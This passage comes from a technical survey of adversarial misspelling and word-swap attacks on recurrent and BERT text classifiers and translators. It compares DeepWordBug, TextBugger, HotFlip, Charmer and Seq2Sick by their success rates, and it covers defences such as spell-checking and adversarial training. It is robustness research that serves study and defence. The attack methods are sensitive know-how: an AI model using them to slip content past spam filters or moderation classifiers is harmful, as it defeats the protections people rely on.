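The derivatives can also guide word replacements when words are one-hot vectors, but the meaning is then much harder to preserve. In the earlier five-word example, the attack would replace "dull" with "brilliant", just as sign matching did. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the two words to have an embedding similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and did not allow the attack to replace very common words or swap one form of a word for another.

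Under these constraints, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two replacements, 2% of the film-review sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, calling "Enigma" a "terrific" name for a film instead of a "good" one changed the classifier's label from negative to positive. The target was a convolutional network, so the figure doesn't show how vulnerable an LSTM would be, and the limit of two replacements kept the number low. Still, the rate is far below the 60% to 75% that attacks with looser synonym rules achieved against an LSTM.

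### Finding the important words without gradients

DeepWordBug, the black-box attack by Gao and colleagues, first ranks the words by importance and then misspells the highest-ranked ones. The attacker needs to see the probabilities that the model assigns. With F as the probability of the current label, Gao and colleagues define three basic scores for a word:

- The replace-one score is the drop in F when the unknown-word token replaces the word.
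- The head score is F for the text up to and including the word, minus F for the text before it.
- The tail score is F for the text from the word to the end, minus F for the text after it.

The scores can disagree. Suppose a model assigns "The film was not good" a 90% probability of being negative. The probability is 65% for "The film was not", 50% for "The film was", 10% for "good" alone, and 50% for an empty text. Replacing "not" in the full sentence with the unknown-word token lowers the probability to 12%, and replacing "good" lowers it to 65%.

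| Word | Replace-one score | Head score | Tail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| good | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.40 |

An attacker who uses the head score will misspell "good", which leaves the model at 65% negative. Using either of the other two scores leads the attacker to misspell "not", which changes the label. The head score fails here because it doesn't account for anything after the word being scored. Gao and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of the head and tail scores, called the combined score.

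The head score takes little computation because a recurrent network computes a state after every word. Applying the output layer to each state gives F for every beginning of the text in a single pass. The tail score needs a separate pass for each starting word. An attacker who can only submit texts and read the results doesn't see the intermediate states, so they also need one query per word for the head score. The single-pass saving applies only to networks that process text in one direction. The LSTM that Gao and colleagues attacked processes it in both directions, and its backward half has to start again for every shortened text.

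After ranking the words, DeepWordBug changes each chosen word by swapping, substituting, deleting or inserting a letter at random. For a word-level model, the type of edit hardly matters, since nearly every misspelling becomes the same unknown-word token. Swaps did slightly worse only because each one counts as two edits against the budget. Changing the vocabulary size from 5,000 to 20,000 words made little difference.

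A string one letter away from a real word is much more likely to be a word itself than a random string is. Of the 75 possible single-letter substitutions in "not", at least 15 give common English words, including "now", "hot" and "nut". Gao and colleagues argue that a misspelling will rarely produce another real word, because there are about 8 billion seven-letter strings and at most 50,000 words in a typical dictionary, but that calculation is about random strings.

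### What the 68% drop means

Gao and colleagues report that the attack, using the tail score and a budget of 30 edits, lowered the accuracy of a word-level LSTM by a relative 68% on average across eight datasets. Average accuracy fell from 84.6% to 27.1%.

| Dataset | Average words per text | Original accuracy | Random words misspelled | Tail score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 41 | 90.5% | 89.3% | 21.3% |
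| DBPedia (encyclopedia entries) | 54 | 98.7% | 95.2% | 28.5% |
| Amazon reviews, two labels | 83 | 95.5% | 93.9% | 42.6% |
| Amazon reviews, five labels | 83 | 62.0% | 61.1% | 17.0% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 85 | 73.4% | 65.7% | 26.5% |
| Yelp reviews, two labels | 130 | 95.9% | 95.4% | 34.5% |
| Yelp reviews, five labels | 131 | 64.7% | 60.9% | 20.8% |
| Enron emails (spam) | 190 | 96.4% | 67.8% | 25.8% |

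Thirty edits is a lot for a short text. Each substitution uses one edit, so the attack can misspell 30 words, which is 16% of an average Enron email but about three quarters of an average news item. In the reading experiment by Rayner and colleagues, about 40% of the words had swapped letters, and random substitutions are harder to read than swaps. The results for the longer reviews and emails are therefore better evidence of what misspelling a modest share of the words can do.

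The random baseline's result on AG's News is also strange. A random choice of 30 words out of 41 would include most of the important ones, yet accuracy fell by only about one point. Many of the edits may have landed on the empty padding after the text, which would make the baseline too weak for a fair comparison.

Another baseline chose the words with the largest gradients, and its average drop was only 16%. The AG's News entry lists a relative drop of 10.13%, but a fall from 90.5% to 48.5% is a relative drop of 46%. Correcting this would raise the average to 21%, still far below 68%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the gradient is a poor measure of a word's importance, but they tested only its size. The size measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the embedding, not what happens when the embedding jumps to that of the unknown-word token. The HotFlip estimate, which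 takes that jump into account, would have been a better comparison.

The tail score suits recurrent networks better than convolutional ones. The replace-one score did best against a character-level convolutional network, with an average relative drop of 49%, compared with 32% for the tail score and 11% for the head score.

### Choosing the edit as well as the word

DeepWordBug chooses a word carefully, then misspells it at random. This is enough against a word-level model with an unknown-word token. In a character-level model, each misspelling has its own effect, so comparing several helps the attacker. TextBugger, the attack by Li and colleagues, compares a small sample of misspellings for each word.

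The Greedy Attack, from Yang, Chen and colleagues' *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2020), masks each position in turn to find the k most important ones, then compares every allowed replacement at each of them. For a text of 279 characters, five edits and an alphabet of 69 symbols, this takes 279 + 5 × 69 = 624 runs of the model. Changing five characters reduced a convolutional news classifier's accuracy to the level of random guessing.

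In word-level attacks on film reviews, Greedy Attack replaced an average of 2.1 words before the label changed, while DeepWordBug masked 25.8. Greedy Attack needed fewer changes partly because some of its replacements altered the meaning. One changed a "fantastic" cast to an "unconvincing" one, which a reader would also count against the film. Other replacements caused clear model errors, as when an LSTM moved a question about the Dave Matthews Band from music to sports after "cup" replaced "band".

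### How much a longer search gains

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared search methods while keeping the allowed replacements the same. If a text has W words with T possible replacements each, a greedy search that tries every replacement at every step needs on the order of W² × T queries. A beam search multiplies that by the beam width. Ranking the words once and then editing them in order takes about W × T queries.

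With 20 editable words and 343 misspellings for each, a greedy search for three edits in different words takes (20 + 19 + 18) × 343 = 19,551 queries. Ranking the words first and testing misspellings of only the top three takes 20 + 3 × 343 = 1,049 queries.

Yoo and colleagues measured success rates with word replacements, not misspellings. These are their results for Yelp reviews and BERT, with replacements from a word embedding or from HowNet, a database of word meanings:

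| Search method | Success, embedding | Queries | Success, HowNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank words, then replace | 33.2% | 187 | 92.3% | 344 |
| Greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 96.6% | 62,346 |

Particle swarm optimisation keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly mixes the best ones. This method and the beam search had the highest success rates for every model and dataset tested, including an LSTM, but they needed many more queries. Changing the allowed replacements made a much larger difference than changing the search method, so a tester who compares two attacks should check that both are allowed the same edits.

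### When greedy search is provably close to the best

Greedy search missed the best pair in the example with edits A, B and C. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved that finding the best set of edits is NP-hard in general, even for some simple classifiers, so no known algorithm can solve every case efficiently. But greedy search does have a guarantee for problems with diminishing returns.

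Let f(S) be the highest score for the wrong label that the attacker can reach by editing only the positions in S. The function is submodular if, for any set X contained in a larger set Y and any position i outside both,

f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y)

If every edit helps at least as much after few other edits as after many, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the improvement from the best set of the same number of edits. The example violates this condition because C adds 0.7 on its own but 1.7 after B, and greedy search reached only 52% of the best result.

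Lei and colleagues proved that f is submodular for two simplified kinds of text classifier. The first is a convolutional network with non-overlapping windows, no negative output weights and no final conversion to probabilities. For this network, the proof also assumes that the attacker uses only replacements that raise every filter's response. The second is a recurrent network whose state is a single number. Its recurrent and output weights must be positive, and its activation function must be non-decreasing and concave, meaning that its slope never increases.

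Real recurrent networks don't meet these conditions. Lei and colleagues' LSTM had 512 hidden units rather than one. A network with one unit and a positive recurrent weight can't represent how "not" reverses "good", because each word pushes the final score in the same direction whatever comes before it. In addition, the hyperbolic tangent is concave only for positive inputs. Moving its input from −2 to −1 raises the output by 0.20, but moving it from −1 to 0 raises it by another 0.76.

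The conversion to probabilities can have the same effect. If the log-odds of the right label start at 4 and two edits each lower them by 2, the probability of the wrong label rises from 2% to 12% and then to 50%. An attacker who can see the scores before the conversion can avoid this by ranking edits on those scores.

In *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) found a case where one replacement had a larger effect after another, in a BERT classifier trained on film reviews. Replacing a word with "get" raised the probability of the wrong label by 2.92 millionths on its own, but by 4.77 millionths when "cinema" had already replaced another word. Both changes are tiny, but the conversion to probabilities doesn't explain why the second is larger, because "get" multiplied the probability by 1.12 in the first case and by 1.18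 in the second. In another example on BERT, from *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021), a replacement gained almost 12 times as much after other replacements as before them.

Even where the 63% guarantee holds, it doesn't ensure a successful attack. If the label changes when the score rises by 3, and the best set of edits raises it by 4, greedy search is only certain to raise it by about 2.5.

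Liu and colleagues therefore let the search undo an edit or swap it for another. The search stops only when no single change helps. In the example, it would go from A and B to B and C. They proved a bound that also covers functions that aren't submodular, though it weakens as the function departs from diminishing returns. In their experiments with word replacements, plain greedy search consistently succeeded less often.

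### Newer character-level search

Many researchers turned from misspellings to word replacements after defences against misspellings improved. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) returns to single characters and presents an attack named Charmer. Charmer places an empty slot before, between and after the characters, so filling a slot inserts a character and emptying a character's position deletes one. A text of 200 characters then has 401 positions. If each position can hold one of 70 symbols or be empty, there are up to 401 × 71 = 28,471 ways to make one edit.

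Charmer narrows the search by putting a space in each position and measuring how much the loss changes. It keeps the 20 most sensitive positions, tries every symbol there, and makes the best edit. That takes 401 + 20 × 71 = 1,821 runs of the model. If the model still predicts the correct label, Charmer repeats the process on the altered text and ranks the positions again, whereas DeepWordBug ranks the words only once.

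The table shows the results against BERT for news items and for sentences from film reviews. The attack by Pruthi and colleagues also searches for the best edit at each step.

| Attack | Success, news | Average edit distance | Success, film reviews | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 60.5% | 11.8 | 81.4% | 3.7 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 90.0% | 6.3 | 90.9% | 2.2 |
| Charmer | 98.5% | 3.7 | 100% | 1.5 |

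Charmer took 8.7 seconds per news item, compared with 0.8 for DeepWordBug and 49.5 for the attack by Pruthi and colleagues. Some of its advantage comes from being allowed to change first and last letters, edit very short words and insert spaces, which a careful misspeller wouldn't do. But when Abad Rocamora and colleagues banned such edits and allowed only one lowercase letter change per word, it still succeeded on 96.65% of the film-review sentences. Neither version rules out edits that produce another real word, so some of the successes may come from changes like "not" to "now".

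These models aren't recurrent, but the search needs only the model's outputs, so it would run on an LSTM without changes, though its success rate could differ. Variants of the older approach are still used. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) ranks words and then alters 10% to 50% of the characters. At the upper end, few readers would recognise the original message.

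HotFlip runs a new search for every text. To avoid this, *White-to-Black* (2019) trains a second model on HotFlip's choices and uses it to attack without gradients. Yang and colleagues' Gumbel Attack also trains a network to choose the edits. It is faster than their Greedy Attack but succeeds less often. Speed matters most to developers who want to generate adversarial examples during training, as Ebrahimi and colleagues did with HotFlip. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) speeds up Charmer for this purpose by attacking a batch of texts in parallel.

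A search that finds no harmful edit doesn't prove that none exists, unless it has tried them all. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) instead calculate a limit on how far a given number of letter edits can move a classifier's output. The method works for convolutional classifiers and needs one forward pass per text. On AG's News, it proved that no single edit could change the classifier's correct answer for 38.80% of the texts, and that no two edits could for 13.93%. The true accuracy under attack lies between such a proven minimum and the accuracy left after the best search.

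## Measuring what misspellings do to classifiers and translators

Finding one harmful misspelling proves that a model can fail, but doesn't show how often it fails. To measure that, a tester must compare the model's accuracy on unaltered text, on text with random misspellings, and under attack at a fixed budget, and check that people still give the altered texts their original labels. Leaving out any of these steps can make a model look much stronger or weaker than it is.

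### How each omission misleads

Accuracy under attack is only meaningful alongside accuracy on unaltered text. A classifier that calls every review positive is useless, but if half of the test reviews are positive, it is right half the time. No misspelling can change its answer, so its accuracy under attack is also 50%, which is higher than BERT's 45.8% after one chosen edit in an experiment described below.

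A tester who ignores the model's accuracy on unaltered text may also attribute errors to the attack that the model would have made anyway. Li and colleagues took altered film reviews that had fooled their LSTM and sent them to Amazon's sentiment service, where 25.1% succeeded. But the service mislabelled 24.7% of unaltered reviews. If the 25.1% includes reviews it already got wrong, the misspellings may have had almost no effect there.

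Tests with random misspellings and tests with chosen ones measure different things. Suppose that 7 of the 6,860 one-edit versions of a text fool a model. A random typo then has a 0.1% chance of causing an error, while an attacker who tries every version always succeeds. Testing only random typos would make this model look safe, and testing only the attack wouldn't show whether ordinary bad spelling is a problem.

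The random typos should also resemble real ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a generator that follows each language's keyboard layout and swaps neighbouring letters only if a typist would type them with different hands. On average, participants judged 10 of 15 English sentences with these typos to be natural, compared with 4.8 when the generator ignored the keyboard. Language models also performed better on the realistic typos, so a cruder baseline exaggerates the harm from careless typing.

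Without a fixed edit budget, a high success rate may only mean that the attack changed most of the text. The budget must also suit the length of the text, as DeepWordBug's 30 edits to a 41-word news item showed.

Dyrmishi and colleagues had people label both the original and the altered texts. If people are less accurate on the altered texts, the original label probably no longer fits some of them. Without the originals for comparison, mistakes on reviews that were ambiguous from the start would be attributed to the edits.

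### Scoring a translation

A translation has no single correct label, so most studies use BLEU, the measure of word overlap mentioned earlier. For runs of one, two, three and four words, BLEU calculates what share of those in the model's output also appear in a human translation. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, reduced if the output is too short.

Suppose the human translation is "The minister praised the brave firefighters in May". If a model writes "June" instead of "May", the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word runs are 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5, and the score is 84 out of 100. If it gets the month right but writes "courageous" instead of "brave", the mismatch breaks more of the longer runs. The shares are then 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5, and the score is 50. BLEU here penalises a harmless synonym far more than a factual error. Researchers therefore calculate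 it over a whole test set, where these distortions partly average out.

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, compared automatic scores with human ratings of translations from attacked texts. For English, the correlation with human ratings was 0.357 for BLEU and 0.497 for chrF, which compares runs of letters instead of words. Neither measure is a close substitute for a human reader, but both can detect a collapse in translation quality.

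A worse translation is the model's fault only if the source text still means the same. Michel and colleagues therefore add two numbers, the similarity between the original and altered source texts and the relative drop in the translation score:

success = s(x, x′) + (q − q′)/q

Here x and x′ are the original and altered source texts, s is their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, and q and q′ are the scores of the two translations. If the translation improves, the drop counts as zero. A total above 1 means that the attack damaged the translation more than the source. These are the results for a word-level LSTM that translates French into English, with three changed words per sentence and chrF as the measure:

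| Change to the French text | Similarity to original | Drop in translation score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any other word | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| One of the 10 nearest words in the embedding | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Swapped letters | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.10 |

Swapped letters did almost as much damage as unrestricted word replacements while changing the source much less. Only swapped letters had a total consistently above 1 across languages and models. Because chrF compares letters, it may favour misspellings over word replacements, but for French a measure that recognises synonyms gave the same ranking.

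### Random errors in every word

The best-known evidence about misspellings in translation comes from Belinkov and Bisk. Their French-to-English model used convolutions to turn the letters of each word into a vector, then two LSTM layers to read the sentence and two more to write the translation. They trained it on transcripts of TED talks and tested it on other talks in which they had altered every eligible word:

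| Change to the French text | Eligible words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.54 |
| Natural errors | about 41% of the words | 17.42 |
| One swap of neighbouring inner letters | four letters or more | 10.52 |
| All inner letters shuffled | four letters or more | 9.71 |
| One letter replaced by a keyboard neighbour | all | 8.26 |
| All letters shuffled | all | 1.71 |

Swapping two letters in each longer word cut the translator's score by three quarters. Shuffling all the inner letters lowered it only slightly more, probably because the swaps had already made most of the longer words unfamiliar.

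Belinkov and Bisk could insert natural errors only for words that had an error in their list of real mistakes, so more than half of the words stayed intact. The higher score on natural errors therefore doesn't show that the model handles real mistakes better than artificial ones. Sperduti and Moreo call such errors "hybrid" because the mistakes are real but an algorithm put them into clean sentences. The resulting error rate of 41% is also higher than most people's.

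Belinkov and Bisk didn't systematically check whether people could understand the test sentences. They asked only one native German speaker, who didn't know the famous scrambled paragraph, to translate a German version of it, and the speaker had no trouble. But the short words in that passage were mostly intact, and the experiment's errors are denser than those in the Durham reading experiment. The results show that the translator is fragile, but not that people would have understood every test sentence.

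When every word contains an error, random errors damage translation about as much as errors chosen by gradient. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, made one edit to each word, either at random or using the gradient estimate from HotFlip. Their translator had the same general design as Belinkov and Bisk's. For French, random insertions lowered BLEU to 4.85 and gradient-chosen ones to 4.74. For German, random swaps lowered it to 4.74 and gradient-chosen ones to 4.94. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that breaking a fragile translator is a poor way to compare attacks.

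Newer translators cope much better with random errors, even when they score about the same as older ones on clean text. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) swapped letters in a growing share of words, measured quality with COMET, a neural network that scores translations, and fitted a line to the loss. From English to French, a small model trained on that language pair scored 87.7 on clean text and GPT-3.5 scored 88.8. According to the fitted lines, a swap in every word would lower the small model's score by 71 points and GPT-3.5's by only 4.5.

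### One or two chosen letters

Pruthi and colleagues tested attacks that change only a letter or two in single sentences from film reviews, using the four edits and the protections for short words and outer letters described earlier. They tried each allowed edit until one changed the label. If none did, they kept the edit that lowered the model's confidence the most and tried every allowed edit to the remaining words.

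The attacks targeted four models. Three were LSTMs that read the sentence in both directions. One looked up each word in a vocabulary, another built each word's vector from its letters, and the third combined the two vectors. The fourth model was BERT, a subword model.

| Model | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| LSTM, words and letters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
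| LSTM, letters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| BERT, word fragments | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

The one-edit figures are exact for these rules, while the two-edit figures are upper limits because the search was greedy. One edit made the word-level LSTM mislabel 26% of the sentences it had labelled correctly. The equivalent figure was 54% for the letter-based LSTM and 49% for BERT.

This ranking is surprising, because a model that reads letters or fragments still receives most of a misspelled word. The explanation is that an attacker has more distinct inputs to try against such a model. Under these rules, an eight-letter word has about 200 misspellings. A word-level model turns nearly all of them into the same unknown-word token, so a second misspelling rarely achieves anything the first did not. A letter-based model receives each one as a different input. If each had an independent 1% chance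 of changing the label, at least one of the 200 would succeed 87% of the time. Real misspellings of a word aren't independent, but having more distinct inputs still gives the attacker more chances to succeed.

The results for separate edit types fit this explanation. By the earlier count, a word has far more possible insertions than keyboard substitutions, and only a few swaps and deletions. If the number of options matters, insertions should do the most damage to a model that can tell them apart:

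| Model, one edit | Swaps only | Deletions only | Keyboard substitutions only | Insertions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, words | 64.3% | 63.7% | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| LSTM, letters | 53.6% | 48.8% | 40.8% | 33.8% |
| BERT, word fragments | 64.1% | 59.2% | 54.3% | 46.2% |

Accuracy falls from left to right in every row, but by only 4 points for the word-level LSTM, compared with 20 for the letter-based one and 18 for BERT.

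When the attacker can't pick the best misspelling, word-level models can become more vulnerable than subword models. In the French experiment by Michel and colleagues, the attacker chose which words to alter but swapped their letters at random. The translation score dropped by 24% for the word-level LSTM and by 20% for a subword LSTM. Smaller units can therefore help with accidental typos but still be a weakness against an attacker who searches for the most damaging misspelling.

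In the human check by Pruthi and colleagues, 48 of 50 attacked reviews that had fooled a model kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unchanged ones. With so few reviews, the true share for attacked text could plausibly be from about 87% to 99%. If it is 96%, as in the sample, then 4% of the successful attacks aren't real errors by the model, and correcting for them would raise BERT's one-edit accuracy only from 45.8% to about 47.6%.

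### TextBugger and longer reviews

One word can decide the sentiment of a single sentence, but a long review usually repeats its verdict. TextBugger, the attack by Li and colleagues, therefore alters several words. In its white-box form, it ranks the words by the derivative of the classifier's confidence and goes through them in order of importance. For each word it prepares five alterations:

- a space inside a short word ("awf ul")
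- a missing inner letter
- a swap of two neighbouring inner letters
- a letter replaced by a look-alike or a keyboard neighbour ("fo0lish")
- another word, taken from the five nearest neighbours in an embedding

The attack runs the classifier on all five candidates and keeps the one that most lowers confidence in the correct label. It ends when the label changes, or fails if the text's similarity to the original, measured with a sentence encoder, is 0.8 or less. The black-box version runs the classifier on each sentence separately to find the ones that matter most, then removes their words one at a time and measures the change in confidence.

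On long film reviews, the white-box attack fooled an LSTM 86.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% for random changes. It would lower the LSTM's accuracy from 90.7% to about 12%. The attack changed 6.9% of the words, or about 15 per review. On short reviews, it succeeded 80.2% of the time and changed 10.2% of the words, or about three per review. Both success rates are far higher than those of the gradient-and-rounding attacks on the same LSTM.

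The black-box form also worked against commercial sentiment services. It succeeded on every long review tested at Microsoft and Amazon, 97.1% at IBM, and 70.1% at Google. At Amazon, it changed only 1.2% of the words, or two to three per review. Li and colleagues informed the companies, which promised fixes, so these figures describe the services as they were in 2018.

TextBugger can also replace words, so misspellings don't account for all of this success. Li and colleagues report that TextBugger used word replacements less than most of the other alterations, but they give no success rate without them. DeepWordBug, which only misspells words, succeeded on 34.5% to 68.1% of the same kind of reviews at the four services while changing 10% of the words. It picks its misspellings at random, so a more careful attack using only misspellings would probably do better.

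In a study with 297 participants, people gave the expected label to 95.5% of original texts and 94.9% of altered ones, which included film reviews and online comments. Participants also marked anything that looked wrong. They found 30.1% of the alterations and 38.0% of the errors that were already in the texts, so the alterations didn't stand out among the existing mistakes.

### Forcing a chosen translation

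In 2017, Facebook's translation system turned an Arabic "good morning" into "attack them", which led to a man's wrongful arrest. According to Ebrahimi and colleagues, the system had confused two words that differ by one character. That error was accidental, and producing a specific error like it on purpose is much harder than producing nonsense, because a translator chooses each word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, while a classifier may have only two labels.

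Ebrahimi and colleagues first tried to remove a chosen word from the English translation without changing the rest. With the gradient estimate, their successful attacks on French and German sentences needed an average of 1.9 edits, compared with 7.7 and 6.5 for random edits. In one example, misspelling the name "Auguste" as "Afuiguste" changed "Augustine" to "Rutgers" in the translation. The translator was poor even without the misspelling, turning 1901 into 1931 and Frankfurt into France.

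They then tried to put a specific word in its place. Even when they aimed for the translator's second most likely word, the success rate was much lower. For the hundredth most likely word, it was less than a tenth of that.

The attack also made some words hard or impossible to read. To change "therapist" to "psychopath" in the translation, it changed "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut", which a German reader might still decipher. To replace "competition" with "throwaway", it changed "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt". Nobody could recover the original word from that string, so it isn't an adversarial example. The rules allowed changes to 20% of the characters in a sentence, and the attack could make all of those changes in one word.

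Replacing whole words makes it easier to force an output. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, attacked LSTM models for translation and summarisation. Shifting the embeddings freely and rounding at the end failed in all 100 attempts to force a word into a summary. They therefore moved the altered embeddings back to real words after every gradient step. They also penalised the sum of the lengths of the shifts, which pushes small shifts to exactly zero and leaves most words unchanged. Their English-to-German results are for sentences with an average of 11.5 words:

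| Chosen words to force into the translation | Success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three | 69.6% | 5.3 |

Forcing three words into the translation meant replacing nearly half of the sentence, and often changed its meaning. To get the German for "dog sits", the attack rewrote "wearing swim trunks jump in the air" as "wearing dog Leon comes in the air". Because the altered sentence mentions a dog, a translation that mentions one is partly correct. Cheng and colleagues checked the meaning of altered texts in their summarisation task with a sentiment classifier. It gave a different result for only 2.2% of them, but a sentence can keep its sentiment while its subject changes completely.

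Cheng and colleagues conclude that such models are inherently more robust than image classifiers, though they didn't attack an image classifier for comparison. They argue that changes to discrete inputs are easier to see, and that a particular sentence is hard to force when the number of possible outputs is almost unlimited. Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, described earlier, is evidence against the second reason, because it could force any phrase on a recurrent model that also outputs whole sentences. A large number of outputs seems to protect a model mainly when the attacker has few useful changes to make. It doesn't protect against an attacker who would accept any wrong translation.

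### Getting past a spelling checker

Most misspellings stop working if a spelling checker corrects the text first. Li and colleagues passed altered film reviews through a checker from Microsoft that takes context into account:

| Sentiment service | TextBugger | After the checker | DeepWordBug | After the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 70.1% | 22.2% | 43.6% | 15.9% |
| IBM | 97.1% | 27.1% | 34.5% | 12.2% |
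| Microsoft | 100% | 32.2% | 56.3% | 15.9% |
| Amazon | 100% | 20.8% | 68.1% | 9.8% |

DeepWordBug is better evidence of what misspellings alone can do, and the checker cut its success rate to between 10% and 16%. TextBugger kept more of its success partly because the checker reversed fewer than 10% of its word replacements.

Natural errors are harder to correct because many are real words in the wrong place. When Belinkov and Bisk gave Google Translate French text with natural errors, its BLEU score fell from 43.3 to 16.7. Accepting the first suggestion from Google's spelling checker for every detected mistake raised the score only to 21.4. In Czech, the checker lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2.

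An attacker who knows about the checker can also search for misspellings that it handles badly. Li and colleagues chose their edits before correcting them, whereas Pruthi and colleagues put an open-source checker in front of the word-level LSTM and tried every edit on the two together. Against swaps alone, the checker raised accuracy after one edit from 64.3% to 76.2%. With all four kinds of edit, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 58.6% to 55.8%. A checker sometimes changes a misspelling to the wrong word, and the attacker needs to find only one such case in each sentence.

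## Protecting a recurrent text model against misspellings

### Correcting the spelling first

The easiest defence is to correct the text before the model reads it, because the developer doesn't have to retrain anything, but this often recovers only a small part of the lost performance. In the French test described above, Google's spell-checker recovered less than a fifth of it. In German, Belinkov and Bisk found that correction raised the BLEU score from 18.6 to 25.0, compared with 38.7 on clean text. Correction made the Czech translations worse, probably because the checker tended to list many inflected forms, and choosing between them takes a good grasp of the grammar. In French and German it often had only one suggestion.

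A spelling checker helps some models more than others against an attacker who chooses the edits. When Pruthi and colleagues put their open-source checker in front of BERT, accuracy after one edit rose from 45.8% to 67.0%, and accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by only 1.3 points. The same checker slightly lowered the word-level LSTM's accuracy under attack. A likely reason is that this LSTM treats nearly all misspellings alike, so the checker's wrong corrections give the attacker more distinct inputs to choose from, whereas with BERT the checker removes more of these options than it adds.

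### Training on misspelled text

A model can also be trained on misspelled text. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained the LSTM-based news classifier from their HotFlip experiments this way. For each training text, they used one backward pass to choose the most harmful letter flips and changed 20% of the characters at once. They compared this with training on random flips and with training on small shifts to the letter embeddings, a method Miyato and colleagues had used on words.

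| Training | Error on unaltered news | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random flips | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Shifted embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Flips chosen by gradient | 7.65% | 69.32% |

If the success rate counts only items that the classifier had labelled correctly, accuracy under attack rose from about 2% to 28%, so the classifier still fails on most items. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mainly to the test attacker, which is stronger than the training attacker because it searches for combinations of flips. Both attackers could only flip letters, since generating insertions and deletions took too long, so the results don't measure protection against those edits. Unlike the robust image classifiers described earlier, this model also became slightly more accurate on unaltered inputs.

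The same approach did little for BERT on film reviews. Pruthi and colleagues repeatedly added misspelled reviews that fooled the current model to the training data, but accuracy after one edit rose only from 45.8% to 47.0%. Adding randomly misspelled reviews instead lowered it to 41.0%. After two edits, both versions did worse than the undefended model. They had learned to classify the misspelled training reviews, but this didn't carry over to misspellings of other words.

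There are too many possible misspellings to cover by training on misspelled copies of the reviews. The collection has 8,544 reviews and a vocabulary of more than 16,000 words. If each word has 100 misspellings on average, there are about 1.6 million, and adding one copy of each review with one misspelled word covers about half a percent of them. Ebrahimi and colleagues had 120,000 news items and altered a fifth of the characters in each, which may be one reason their training worked better.

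### Why practice on one kind of error doesn't carry over

Belinkov and Bisk trained their French translator, which has LSTM layers, on several kinds of error and tested each version on all of them. These are the BLEU scores:

| Errors in training | Clean text | Swaps | All letters shuffled | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
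| Swaps | 39.01 | 42.56 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| All letters shuffled | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.49 | 10.56 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 12.45 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Shuffles, typos and natural errors | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Each version of the model performs well on the errors it was trained on. Training on shuffled words also helps with swaps, which are a milder form of shuffling, but it makes keyboard typos even more harmful.

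Training on shuffled words seems to teach the translator to ignore the order of letters, which doesn't protect it against keyboard typos because they change which letters are present. Letter positions carry no information in shuffled words, and after training on them, each of the translator's convolutional filters, which read six letters at a time, gave nearly equal weight to all six positions, in effect averaging the letters. A simpler translator that always averages the letters of a word scored 34.26 on both clean and scrambled French, but only 4.27 on keyboard typos.

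In a sample of about 40 natural German errors, 34% came from how words sound, such as "gekrigt" for "gekriegt", and 32% were missing letters. None of the artificial errors were of either kind. The version trained on natural errors also had an advantage in the test because the training and test errors came from the same list, and some misspellings appeared in both.

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, added the missing kind. During training they left 60% of words intact and gave the rest a random deletion, insertion, substitution or swap, in equal shares. Their translator was not recurrent, but it also used convolutions to read the letters of each word. They tested it on German text with natural errors in 39% of the words:

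| Errors in training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 12.49 |
| Substitutions only | 11.99 |
| Swaps only | 14.04 |
| Insertions only | 15.00 |
| Deletions only | 17.39 |
| All four | 23.34 |

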